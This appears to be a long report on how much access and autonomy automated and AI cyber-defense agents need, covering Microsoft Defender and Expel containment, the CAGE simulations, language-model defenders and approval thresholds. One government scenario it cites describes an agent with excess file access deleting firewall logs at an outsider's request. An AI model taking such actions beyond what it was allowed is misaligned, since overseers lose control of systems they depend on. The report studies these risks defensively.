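| Kill a process | Permission to stop files, or a remote shell | The machine's sensor | Most programs on the machine | Restart the program; restore the file if possible | With a shell, almost anything on the machine |
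| Open a remote shell | Machine.LiveResponse, or an analyst's live response role | The machine's sensor, as SYSTEM | Machines where the company allows sessions | No general undo | Almost anything; on a domain controller, control of the directory |
| Rebuild a machine | Device management administrator, or physical access | The machine | Machines the system manages | Restore data from backup | Often, installing software and changing settings |

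### How Microsoft's automatic attack disruption works

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption combines several of these actions. It links alerts from machines, accounts, mail and cloud services into a single incident, identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. It uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models, and acts only when its confidence is high.

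In the example network, Defender might link the alert on the sales laptop to the burst of ticket requests and then to the backup account's logon from the wrong machine. It could then isolate the laptop, have every sensor block the backup account, and disable that account in Active Directory. If the company had copied the account to Entra ID, Defender could disable it there too, through an application that Microsoft manages.

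To get all of this, the company needs an eligible subscription and the product each action depends on. Containing a device, for example, requires Defender for Endpoint, with its search for unknown devices on the standard setting. Disabling an Active Directory account requires a Defender for Identity sensor on a domain controller.

Companies sort their machines into groups and choose how much Defender may do to each group without approval. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that attack disruption can act without approval even on groups set to "Semi", the level at which a person has to approve some or all remediation actions. To exempt a group, the company has to choose "no automated response", which also turns off automated investigation. Putting the database server in a Semi group therefore doesn't ensure that a person will approve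 any containment.

The time limits vary by action. Automatic isolation, which Microsoft began previewing in May 2026, ends after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. It applies only to staff workstations, so it would not cut off the database server. On domain controllers and similar critical machines, Defender blocks selected ports and directions of traffic so that the machines keep working. Check Point, another security vendor, limits automatic isolation to one day by default and makes an administrator's approval optional, as described in its *Isolate compromised Endpoint Security device (enforced by Endpoint)*. A disabled account stays disabled until someone or something enables it.

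One of the company's own programs can re-enable an account that the defender agent has disabled. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. During an attack, this script could turn the account the attacker is using back on. The agent would then need to check that the account was still disabled, rather than rely on the success message from its first command.

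A company can also exclude particular users, groups of machines or network addresses from attack disruption. This requires at least the Security Administrator role, and Microsoft advises against it because attackers could use whatever the company excludes. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, excluding an account does not protect it from automatic responses to custom detections, which are rules the company writes itself. The backup account could therefore be on the exclusion list and still lose access because of such a rule. To turn attack disruption off entirely, the company has to open a support case.

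Analysts can reverse the actions from the incident page or from Defender's Action center, which lists what the system has done. Microsoft also lists the measures still in force, which is useful when some expire and others do not. Undoing an action restores access but does not recover a backup that was missed in the meantime. It can also let the attacker back in if analysts do it before they finish investigating.

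The reach of a single request is growing. Microsoft (2026) announced in August that, from mid-October, analysts would be able to disable all of a person's linked accounts in one step. This saves time when an attacker has stolen several of an employee's passwords, but a false alarm would lock the employee out of every linked account at once.

### Expel's way of disabling the same account

Expel, a company that runs security operations for its customers, disables accounts by a different route. Expel's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* sets out the steps:

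1. Expel uploads a PowerShell script, written in Windows' command language, to the customer's live response library.
2. Its software opens a remote session on a domain controller and runs the script, which disables the account in Active Directory.
3. It tries to make Active Directory send the change to Entra ID.
4. Whether or not that works, it disables the account in Entra ID separately and revokes its sessions.

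The account may still be able to reach some cloud resources for up to 90 minutes, because access tokens Microsoft has already issued remain valid until they expire.

For an ordinary employee's account, the result is much the same as with Microsoft's method. In both cases, the final change on the domain controller probably happens with LocalSystem's rights. The methods differ in what the requester can ask the controller to do. An analyst's role in Microsoft's portal allows a few fixed actions on accounts, whereas Expel's permission for live response allows it to run any script it chooses. A thief who stole the analyst's role could disable accounts or force password changes, but one who stole Expel's credential could run a script that created a new domain administrator.

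Expel also asks for other broad permissions, including managing the script library, reading and changing data about all machines, and reading and changing data in the cloud directory. The customer must also allow live response on servers and the use of unsigned scripts. A signature would show who approved a script and that nobody had changed it since. Microsoft warns that allowing unsigned scripts may increase exposure to threats.

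Expel promises to use unsigned scripts only for the actions the customer has chosen: disabling and enabling accounts, killing processes and deleting files. Customers can also list accounts that Expel should always or never disable, and Expel passes decisions about any other accounts to the customer. These limits would not restrict someone who stole Expel's credential.

Expel's automatic action would not solve the backup account problem either, because it does not work on administrators. This limit does not come from a lack of rights on the domain controller, since a script running there as LocalSystem could disable a domain administrator. The customer accepts the risk of a credential that can control the whole directory, but still needs another way to handle the most dangerous accounts.

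Expel's method also requires the domain controllers to be in a group with at least the Semi level of automation. A company that had set them to "no automated response" would have to change that setting, and Microsoft's attack disruption could then act on them too.

Expel's design has the practical advantage of working through Defender for Endpoint, without a Defender for Identity sensor. A company with many different systems may find it easier to run scripts than to buy another product for each action. But if the company already has Defender for Identity, there is little reason to give an agent that only needs to disable accounts a remote shell on a domain controller.

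### Which credentials the agent itself needs

Nearly all these actions need administrator-level rights on some system. Isolating a laptop, refusing an account and killing another user's process depend on a highly privileged sensor. Changing a firewall or switch requires administrator rights on that device. Disabling an account is a partial exception, because an account with narrower rights can disable ordinary users, though usually not domain administrators. A TCP reset requires control of the monitoring device, but no administrator rights on the machines at either end.

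The defender agent can usually leave those rights with the program that carries out the action. To isolate a laptop, it can hold the Machine.Isolate permission while the sensor holds the rights over the laptop. To disable an account, it can send the request to a service that accepts only that command. For a firewall, a small program could hold the administrator credential and let the agent block an address but not open a route. The company would have to protect that program as carefully as the firewall, but a thief who stole only the agent's credential would gain much less access.

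An agent can do a lot of harm by using even a narrow permission repeatedly. If it has access to every device group, it could use Machine.Isolate to cut off all 1,000 machines one by one. Microsoft's device groups can limit which machines a person may isolate, and Microsoft is previewing a way to choose which remote actions a domain controller will accept.

A remote shell is different because the agent chooses the commands. If the shell runs as LocalSystem, permission to open it amounts to administrator rights, even without an administrator's password. On the sales laptop, that puts one machine at risk, but on a domain controller it makes the agent a Tier 0 system.

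The agent probably doesn't need a shell during the first hours of an intrusion. The company can predefine commands to isolate the laptop, disable the backup account and block the attacker's address. Cleanup is harder to reduce to fixed commands, because the attacker may have added a hidden account, changed a Group Policy or scheduled a program to start next month. Someone has to investigate and repair what they find, often with administrator rights, but by then the attack may be contained and there is usually time for a person to open the shell.

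## What automated defense competitions grant and what they show

For about a decade, researchers have held competitions in which automated defenders act without human approval. The rules set out what each defender may do, and the scores roughly measure how much its actions help and how much disruption they cause. Most of these defenders work in simulators, where wiping the wrong machine harms nobody.

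### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven automated systems competed without human help, each protecting its own copy of the same programs while attacking the other teams' copies. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting as a purpose-built network with no outside connection.

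A system could change its own server by replacing a program with a patched version or by adding rules that filtered the traffic reaching the program. DARPA scored each program by multiplying its scores for availability, security, and successful attacks on other teams. A patch that broke features or slowed the program down reduced its availability score. Installing any patch also took the program offline for one round, so it scored nothing for that round. Each system therefore had to judge whether a flaw was dangerous enough to justify an outage, much as a SOC does before it isolates a server.

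In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ended in 2025, systems found and patched flaws in the source code of open-source software. They had no authority over a running network, so the contest provides little evidence about the access a network defender needs.

### One defender and 13 machines: CAGE 2

The CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges are closer to the work of a SOC. Their organizers are part of a defense research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The challenges run on a simulator called CybORG, and most entrants use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by points. In CAGE 1 and 2, a single defender protects a small company network. In CAGE 3, several defenders protect a network of drones, and in CAGE 4, a team of defenders protects a larger network with many users.

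*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, in which the network supports a factory. Its 13 machines are five user machines, three company servers, the defender's own machine, three operational machines and the operational server, which the factory cannot do without. The attacker starts with full control of one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from there. To take over another machine, the attacker has to find it, see which services it runs, exploit a flaw in one of them and then raise its own privileges to full control.

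The defender takes one action per step:

- **Sleep** does nothing.
- **Monitor** scans the whole network.
- **Analyse** examines one machine in detail.
- **Decoy** sets up a fake service on a machine to waste the attacker's time. There are eight kinds.
- **Remove** expels an attacker who does not yet have full control of the machine, but fails otherwise.
- **Restore** returns a machine to a clean state and works even if the attacker has full control.

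Eleven of these actions must each target one of the 13 machines. With Sleep and Monitor, which need no target, that makes 145 possible actions. The defender receives 52 bits describing the network, four for each machine (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*).

The defender can only lose points:

| What happens in a step | Points |
|---|---|
| The attacker fully controls a user machine or an operational machine | −0.1 for each, not counting the starting machine |
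| The attacker fully controls a server | −1 for each |
| The defender uses Restore | −1 |
| The attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |

One Restore therefore costs as much as leaving the attacker in control of a user machine for ten steps.

Against an attacker that headed straight for the operational server, the best entrants lost between 11 and 14 points over 100 steps, so they allowed at most slightly more than one disruption per episode on average, and probably far fewer. The winning entry mostly looked for the attacker and removed it before it gained full control, while the next two relied on decoys. When there was no attacker, nearly all the entrants lost no points, so they were not restoring machines needlessly.

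In one simulator, visibility was of little use to a defender without any authority to act. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) compared a defender that only monitored with an ordinary trained one, on a version of CAGE 2 with 16 machines and 200 steps. Against an attacker that targeted the operational server, the monitoring defender lost 3,937.68 points and the trained one lost 729.19.

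### A team of defenders and working users: CAGE 4

CAGE 4 makes disruption more realistic by adding people who need the network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its layout. The attacker starts in a contractor's network, which no agent defends. One agent defends the headquarters, which has a public access zone, an administration zone and an office zone. Two deployed networks each have a restricted zone and an operational zone, and each of these four zones has its own agent. The five agents see only their own zones, and each can send the others one byte per step.

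The agents have the same kinds of action as in CAGE 2, and can also block or allow traffic between zones. The right choice changes during an episode, which has a planning phase and two missions. During the missions, the rules cut off certain zones, and the agents must block forbidden connections without blocking the ones users need. Simulated users work throughout, and occasionally one falls for a phishing message, which gives the attacker another machine.

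All five agents share one score. It falls when the attacker disrupts a service, and when users cannot do their work or reach a service, whether the cause is the attacker, a blocked route or a machine that an agent is restoring. An agent that blocks everything will therefore score badly even if it stops the attack.

Actions also take time in CAGE 4. Restore takes five steps, Remove takes three, and Analyse or deploying a decoy takes two (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*). An agent that restores the wrong machine can do nothing else for five steps while the attacker keeps moving.

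### The access these simulated defenders have

The CAGE 2 defender works from one machine in the server subnet and can restore any machine on the network from there. In effect, it starts with a device management administrator's credential for the whole network.

In CAGE 4, each defending agent can restore machines only in its own zones. This is a form of least privilege, because someone who took over the agent for one operational zone could not wipe machines at headquarters. But the simulated attacker cannot take over a defending agent. It can discover machines, exploit them, raise its privileges, degrade or disrupt services, and withdraw, but it cannot steal the defender's credentials or send commands in the defender's name.

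In these challenges, a defender can therefore lose points for using a permission but not for holding one. It can always ignore an action it does not need, so an extra action cannot lower the best score it could achieve. The main reason to withhold access is the risk that someone will steal or misuse it, and the score does not include that risk, so an entrant's success with the power to restore all 13 machines does not show that a company should grant the same power.

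The scores are more useful as evidence about fixed commands. The agents choose commands from a list and cannot write their own, so they resemble an agent that may isolate laptops more than one with a remote shell. Good results suggest that a short list of commands can be enough to contain an attacker. However, the simulated attackers are as limited as the defenders. In CAGE 2, Restore always works, but a real intruder may have created a hidden directory account that would survive rebuilding a laptop. Neither CAGE 2 nor CAGE 4 lets the defender disable an account, so the hardest decision in the example network, whether to disable the backup account, never comes up.

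### How scoring affects the use of costly actions

A defender that can wipe machines may do so far too often. Bates and colleagues studied how this depends on the scoring scheme used in training. They used a faster version of CAGE 2 with the same network and attacker, trained 25 agents under each scheme, and then ran them for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

One group of agents trained with the standard CAGE 2 scoring. Another earned one point for each step in which the attacker took over no new machines and was still among the user machines. This much simpler scheme did not penalize the use of Restore.

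| Average per 100 steps | Standard scoring | Simple scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Restores in total | 85.58 | 66.33 |
| Restores on user machines | 16.31 | 62.93 |
| Restores on company servers | 57.36 | 3.01 |
| Times the attacker had full control of a company server | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Penalizing Restore did not make the agents use it sparingly. Bates and colleagues suggest that the standard scoring leads agents to restore servers, because restoring a user machine carries the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps. The attacker can then stay on the user machines and keep attacking the servers. With simple scoring, agents mostly cleaned the user machines, which stopped the attacker earlier. That is usually better for a company, since wiping a sales laptop affects one person rather than everyone who depends on a server.

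The attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often with the simple scoring as with the standard scoring, although still only in about one of every four episodes. In the worst 5% of cases, the attacker compromised an average of 3.11 machines with the simple scoring, against 2.02 with the standard scoring. A company that cares most about its production database might reasonably prefer the standard scoring.

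Both groups used Restore far more than good defenders need to. Each use deducts one point, and the best CAGE 2 entrants lost at most 14 points over 100 steps against the same kind of attacker, so they can have used it at most about 14 times. The agents that Bates and colleagues trained with the standard scoring lost about 99 points, so the figure of 86 Restores describes fairly weak agents. Better training might have removed much of the difference between the two groups. The result still suggests that a penalty may not be enough to restrain a newly trained agent that has permission to wipe machines.

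### What the audit of CAGE 4 found

Researchers usually compare new CAGE 4 defenders with KEEP and H-MARL, the two whose code and trained models are public. KEEP, by the team Cybermonic, represents the network as a graph of connected machines, files and ports. It came fifth of 14 in the competition. H-MARL, from *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, has a top-level policy that chooses between more specialized ones.

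In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of the benchmark. They first reran both defenders, which averaged −191.34 (KEEP) and −131.34 (H-MARL), close to the published results. A defender that does nothing scores −6,592.68. Both defenders avoid at least 97% of that loss, which is strong evidence that acting helps in this simulator.

Smaller differences are much harder to interpret. If an agent sends a command while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the command without an error message. The challenge's documented observations do not indicate that the agent is busy. The team still loses a point for a discarded Restore, as if it had run, but the published reward tables do not list this penalty.

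Penalties for using Restore make up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL's. KEEP sends 77.46 Restores per 500-step episode and H-MARL sends 37.20. When Rice and colleagues ran the two on the same episodes, H-MARL scored 50.89 points higher, and 40.3 of those points came from lower Restore penalties. Most of its lead therefore comes from using Restore less often, not from keeping attackers out more effectively. Using fewer Restores may well be a good thing, but how good depends on how much disruption a Restore actually causes.

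Both defenders normally check whether they are busy before sending a command. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL, the defender sent an extra 145.98 Restores per episode, all of which the simulator discarded. The score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, even though the actions that took effect were the same as before and the network was defended equally well.

Discarded commands also matter when someone supervises the defender. Rice and colleagues tested a scripted supervisor that knew which machines were compromised and ordered Restores, against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services. When the supervisor sent orders immediately, only 60.5% took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL. When it waited until the agent was free, scores improved by 172.7 points with KEEP and 316.3 with H-MARL. A person who overrides an automated defender on a real network could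 have the same trouble if the console does not confirm that an order took effect.

For anyone deciding on privileges, the most worrying result is that only 45.6% of KEEP's Restores hit a machine where the attacker was present. The rest wiped about 42 clean machines per episode. Each of these wipes incurs the same Restore penalty, and users may also lose some work. On the example network, wiping the production database server by mistake would do far more harm than wiping a laptop, but KEEP's score barely reflects that difference.

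Scores also vary a lot by chance and with the attacker. KEEP chooses partly at random, and two sets of 100 episodes with the same defender differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two entries in the competition were only 4.65 points apart. Against the more disruptive attacker, both KEEP and H-MARL lost about six times as many points as usual. The finding that acting is far better than doing nothing still holds, but a difference of 20 points is not a good reason for a company to give one agent more authority than another. Rice and colleagues also know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

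### Language models as defenders

Castro and colleagues used language models to control all five CAGE 4 agents and compared them with a retrained KEEP. The team running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547.2 across several attackers, while KEEP averaged −493. An episode also took about 100 times as long with the language models. Each experiment had only two episodes, but the gap in scores is too large for that to matter much.

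The instructions probably explain part of the poor result. They warned that Restore and traffic blocking could disrupt users, and the models chose decoys and analysis more often. The instructions also left out the option to wait. Rice and colleagues point out that in about a fifth of its decisions in an episode, one agent typically noted that its decoy was not finished and ordered an analysis anyway, a command the simulator discards. The models also made plain mistakes, such as confusing messages from two other agents. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and current models are far more capable.

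A newer experiment, described in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026), had the opposite result. It used Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The defender could isolate a machine, place a decoy or do nothing. Its planner chose a part of the network to protect for five steps, and its executor chose the actions there. The largest network had 1,010 machines, about as many as the example company has.

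| Planner | Executor | Steps in which the attacker took another machine | Steps in which the attacker disrupted its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on this network | Trained on this network | 17.95% | 15.20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trained on this network | 11.75% | 9.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00% | 0.00% |

Llama 3.3 had no training for this task, yet it did far better than agents trained on this network, provided it also chose the individual actions. Results for other models varied widely. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did about as badly as the trained agents, and a 70-billion-parameter model specialized in security did only slightly better than those agents. Each setup ran for just 20 episodes from a single random seed, against a scripted attacker.

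The results also do not show how much the successful model disrupted the network. The scoring deducts one point for isolating a machine and another ten if the attacker was not there. It also deducts 0.1 points per step for each isolation, but these recurring deductions are capped at 1.5 points per step, so once 15 isolations or decoys are in place, another adds nothing to them. More importantly, Llama had not trained on these penalties, and none of the three published measures includes the number of isolated machines. With one action per step, Llama could have isolated up to 100 of the 1,010 machines in an episode. Before using the model on a live network, a SOC would need to know whether it stopped the attacker by isolating three machines or 90.

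### Experiments that change what the defender may do

A few experiments do vary the defender's authority, although none was set up to find the least access a defender needs.

Bates and colleagues ran an experiment in a simpler simulator called Yawning Titan. In one version, the defender could only scan the network or restore a machine. In another, it could also place decoys. On a network of ten machines, when the defender moved before the attacker in each step, the best agents left an average of 0.90 machines compromised without decoys and none with them. The extra action made a better defense possible, but some agents failed to learn how to use it. Agents trained with a complicated scoring scheme left an average of 2.39 machines compromised with decoys, compared with 1.53 without.

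Restricting an agent's choices can help it. Rice and colleagues discuss another CAGE 4 defender, HC-MARL, which has a filter that limits its actions according to signs of compromise. It scored −146.2 with the filter and −388.5 without it. This is encouraging for companies that want an agent to act only where there is evidence of an intruder. But the filter is part of the agent's own software, so it would not stop someone who stole the agent's credentials.

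The experiment closest to a test of access used real operating systems on virtual machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues let one language model attack a network while others defended it, and tried three arrangements:

- One defender agent on a single machine that lay on an important route through the network.
- One agent on every machine, each protecting only its own.
- One agent with full administrator rights on all the machines, which it could log on to remotely.

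Without a defender, the attacker captured every target on networks of six and 30 machines. With the most effective defensive arrangement, it captured none. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested defenders on more realistic commercial training networks. In one scenario, the defenders reduced the number of machines the attacker took from all 16 to none. In another, they reduced it by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed.

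These results show that language models can defend real systems, at least for the length of an exercise. They are less informative about privilege. When every machine has its own agent, each agent has less access than a central one would, but there are also many more agents and they do not coordinate. A difference in results could come from access, the number of agents or coordination. The comparison also includes a model from the researchers' own company, Alias Robotics, which has an interest in the model doing well.

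In one of the realistic scenarios, that model lost 11 of the 13 machines to the attacker, as many as with no defender. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, and removed malicious software that Opus had left in place, but it did not replace the network's passwords, and it locked itself out. An agent that can change passwords and access rules can cut off its own access by mistake, which the fixed commands in CAGE do not allow.

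Another approach gives the model no direct control over the network. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a language model investigates and files a report in a fixed format, and separate software decides whether to act on it. In 18 trials, this produced 13 valid blocks and one justified decision not to act. The software rejected the other four reports because their format was wrong. A rejection rate of more than one in five would be a serious problem during a real intrusion, and the agent would at least need to correct its report and try again.

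*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 85.7% of defensive systems in research can carry out some actions, usually lower-risk ones such as sorting alerts or running a prepared response. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers on attack and defense and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act but have not yet put firm limits on the agents' authority.

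A proper test of least privilege would change only the agent's permissions and keep the agent, network and attacker the same. On the example network, one version might be able to isolate laptops and disable ordinary accounts, while another could also disable domain administrators and run commands on the domain controllers. The attacker would have to be able to steal and use the agent's credentials. Otherwise the test, like CAGE, would not measure the risk of giving the agent more access.

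## When the defender may act without approval

In the competitions, the defenders never had to ask permission, and the worst result of a mistake was a lower score. On a live network, the company has to decide which actions its agent may take without an analyst's approval. Waiting for approval may give the attacker time to get from the sales laptop to the backup account, but an agent that acts without it may cut off the production database because of a false alarm.

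### The case for speed

Attackers now use AI agents too. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (November 30, 2026) describes tools such as ARTEX and HexStrike, which use language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they target more organizations and work faster, though CISA does not say how much faster.

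Most published figures on the speed of attacks come from companies that sell security products or services. Euro One's *When attacks move at machine speed, SOC capacity becomes the constraint* (2026) cites a finding by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, that access can pass from one group of attackers to another in less than 30 seconds. An alert that looks like a minor infection can therefore become serious almost at once. But the 30 seconds covers only the handover, and an intruder may need much longer to move from the first laptop to a second machine.

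A much longer figure also appears in arguments for autonomy. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026), who runs Sevii, a company that sells autonomous defense, writes that attackers get a 241-day head start on average. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on sorting alerts with AI, cites the same number from IBM, another vendor, as the time organizations take to identify and contain a breach. Skipping approval can shorten only the part of that time after detection, so it would not help if nobody picked out the alert on the sales laptop.

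After an alert, approval can easily become the slowest step. In Microsoft's QNET example, Defender isolated the machine 128 seconds after the first alerts. Waiting ten minutes for an analyst's approval would have made this take nearly six times as long.

Approval may take longer than ten minutes. Antipov's (2026) article on AI investigators in the SOC, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, reports a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the vendor Vectra AI. Their organizations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unaddressed. Antipov notes that these figures are self-reported, not drawn from system records, and that Vectra sells threat detection. Still, an approval request in such a queue could wait for hours.

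The person who gets the request may also not know what to do. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at two in the morning and may first have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. The utility could have worked this out months earlier. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security vendor, thinks the practical point of Countershift, the FBI's new six-step program, is that organizations should decide in advance who has the authority to act.

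### A threshold for isolating a machine

A simple rule can help with that decision. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker controls the machine, *C* the cost of isolating it by mistake, and *L* the loss that isolation prevents if the attacker is there.

If the agent isolates the machine, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it was wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the agent does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. Isolation is the better choice when

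*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

For the example network, the company might use these figures, which are illustrative:

| Machine | Cost of a wrong isolation (*C*) | Loss avoided (*L*) | Isolate when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Production database | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | 23% |

If the agent isolates the laptop by mistake, one employee loses an afternoon of work, so the agent could be wrong about 250 times for each time it was right before the lost work outweighed the damage prevented. Isolating the database stops the company from taking orders, so the agent needs much better evidence before doing it, even though an attack on the database would also do far more damage.

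*L* is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it depends on how far the attacker could get from that machine. While the backup account is in Domain Admins, an intruder on any laptop may be able to reach the whole company. Removing the account from that group would lower *L* and give analysts more time to think. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, also quoted by Zurier, similarly wants organizations to enforce least privilege and eliminate standing administrator permissions, and warns against putting defensive AI on top of "a broken foundation".

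### How false alarms change the answer

To use the rule, the company needs to estimate *p* from an alert. Suppose, again for illustration, that its sensors record a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones.

The detector then raises an average of 9.9 real alerts and about 100 false ones a day, so only about 9% of alerts are real. Harmless events are so common that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms.

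A 9% chance is well above the laptop's threshold but well below the database's. Isolating the laptop avoids an expected loss of about $4,500 at an expected cost of $182. Isolating the database avoids about $90,000 at an expected cost of $273,000. Given the same alert on both, the agent should isolate the laptop but leave the database connected.

The answer depends heavily on how common attacks are. If the ten malicious events came over a month instead of a day, only about one alert in 300 (0.33%) would be real, which is too few to justify isolating even the laptop. Few companies know how many attacks they face, so they should not put much trust in a threshold as precise as 0.4%.

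The rule also applies to each alert separately. An agent that isolated a laptop after every alert would make about 100 mistakes a day. If each involved a different machine, a tenth of the company's 1,000 machines would go offline. The help desk could not keep up, and a wrong isolation would soon cost more than $200. The company therefore needs a limit on how many machines the agent may isolate, as well as a threshold for each one.

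### When a second check is worth the delay

The agent could also ask someone to check before it acts. For the laptop, even a perfect check would save only $182 on average by preventing wrong isolations. If waiting for the check let a real attacker do another $30,000 of damage, the delay would cost about $2,700 on average, so it makes sense to isolate the laptop first and check afterward.

For the database, a perfect check would save $273,000 on average compared with isolating it immediately. The delay would cost only $90,000 on average, even if it made the isolation useless. So the company should check first, although a faster check would be better.

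Real checks are far from perfect. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate incidents, reports that its agent recognized 97.1% of real attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms. It lists rates of 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts, but those are typical values from security operations center (SOC) data, and no analysts took the test.

If this agent checked the alerts in the example, it would confirm about 9.6 of the 9.9 real ones and 26.6 of the 100 false ones, so 26.5% of the confirmed alerts would be real. That is just enough to justify isolating the database. If a human analyst checked them instead, the share would be between 22% and 31%, depending on the figures used, so isolating the database would still be a close decision.

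The *SIR-Bench* agent's accuracy also depends on the type of attack. On alerts about malicious files, like the one on the sales laptop, it rejected only 47.8% of the false alarms, partly because the machines did not log enough. Its confirmation would raise the probability of a real attack to about 15%, still too low for the defender to act on the database without approval. These calculations assume that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both mistake an unusual software installer for malware, the second check adds little.

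With the same figures, the rule would have the agent isolate the laptop even after an analyst had called the alert false, because there would still be a 1% to 2% chance that it was real. No sensible company would do this, which suggests that $200 is too low, perhaps because it leaves out the help desk's work and the annoyance of employees who lose the use of their laptops for no reason.

### How well people check an AI's work

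These calculations assume that the analyst looks at the evidence. People often rely too much on automated advice, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favorable attitude toward AI. These people were not security analysts, but the result should worry anyone who designs an approval screen. If analysts can approve an action with one click but need five searches to find a reason to refuse, many will probably approve it.

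*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports more encouraging results for a Microsoft agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Security analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. When the agent called an email malicious, they did not tend to accept its verdict without checking. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a customer story.

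A verdict like this usually comes before a request to contain something. The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. According to Antipov, analysts who saw a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without one. This figure is hard to assess without the number of analysts and each group's miss rate. Antipov's result does not contradict Bono's finding, since analysts may examine an accusation carefully and still accept an all-clear without much thought.

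For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations center (SOC) practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who test a company's defenses by attacking them. The interviewees valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. False alarms have long been the main burden of SOC work, but as the interviewees hand more of that work to AI, they worry more about attacks that go unnoticed because people trust the model too much.

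These are opinions, and some predate the current models. The interviewees also put much of the blame on their own SOCs, which they did not consider ready. Even so, they were very willing to adopt the technology, and many felt that competition left them little choice. A survey in a sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), found that 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027.

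An approval step doesn't catch attacks that the agent dismisses, because the agent asks for approval only before it acts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared AI approaches to sorting 1,247 alerts. Five approaches all missed the same 26 attacks. A new system, AIDA, passed 23 of those to an analyst and missed seven attacks in total.

One cause was that some approaches dismissed alerts without finding any records about them. AIDA never reached a final decision on a real attack without retrieving at least some evidence. This matters because, as Antipov explains, if a network log never arrived, nobody can tell from its absence whether a program contacted the attacker's server. A company could therefore forbid its agent to close an alert after a search that finds no records. This rule would take some of the analysts' time but cannot disrupt the network.

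### What governments and vendors recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance released on May 1, 2026, recommends using agentic AI only for low-risk tasks.

Much of the guidance is about what can go wrong when an agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on the company's machines. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The underlying problem is that the agent had access to those logs without needing it, which a faster or slower approval process would not have fixed.

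The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* allows more autonomy, but its rules are not fully consistent. Its rule for autonomous actions would cover isolating a laptop, yet it also calls for human approval of any "high impact or state-changing" action, and isolation changes the laptop's state. The sensible reading is that people can approve a category of small actions in advance. In uncertain cases, the agent would propose a response for a person to review.

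In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organizations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy as they gain confidence in it. An organization can therefore start with the caution of the May guidance and move to the faster responses described in the Directorate's own paper.

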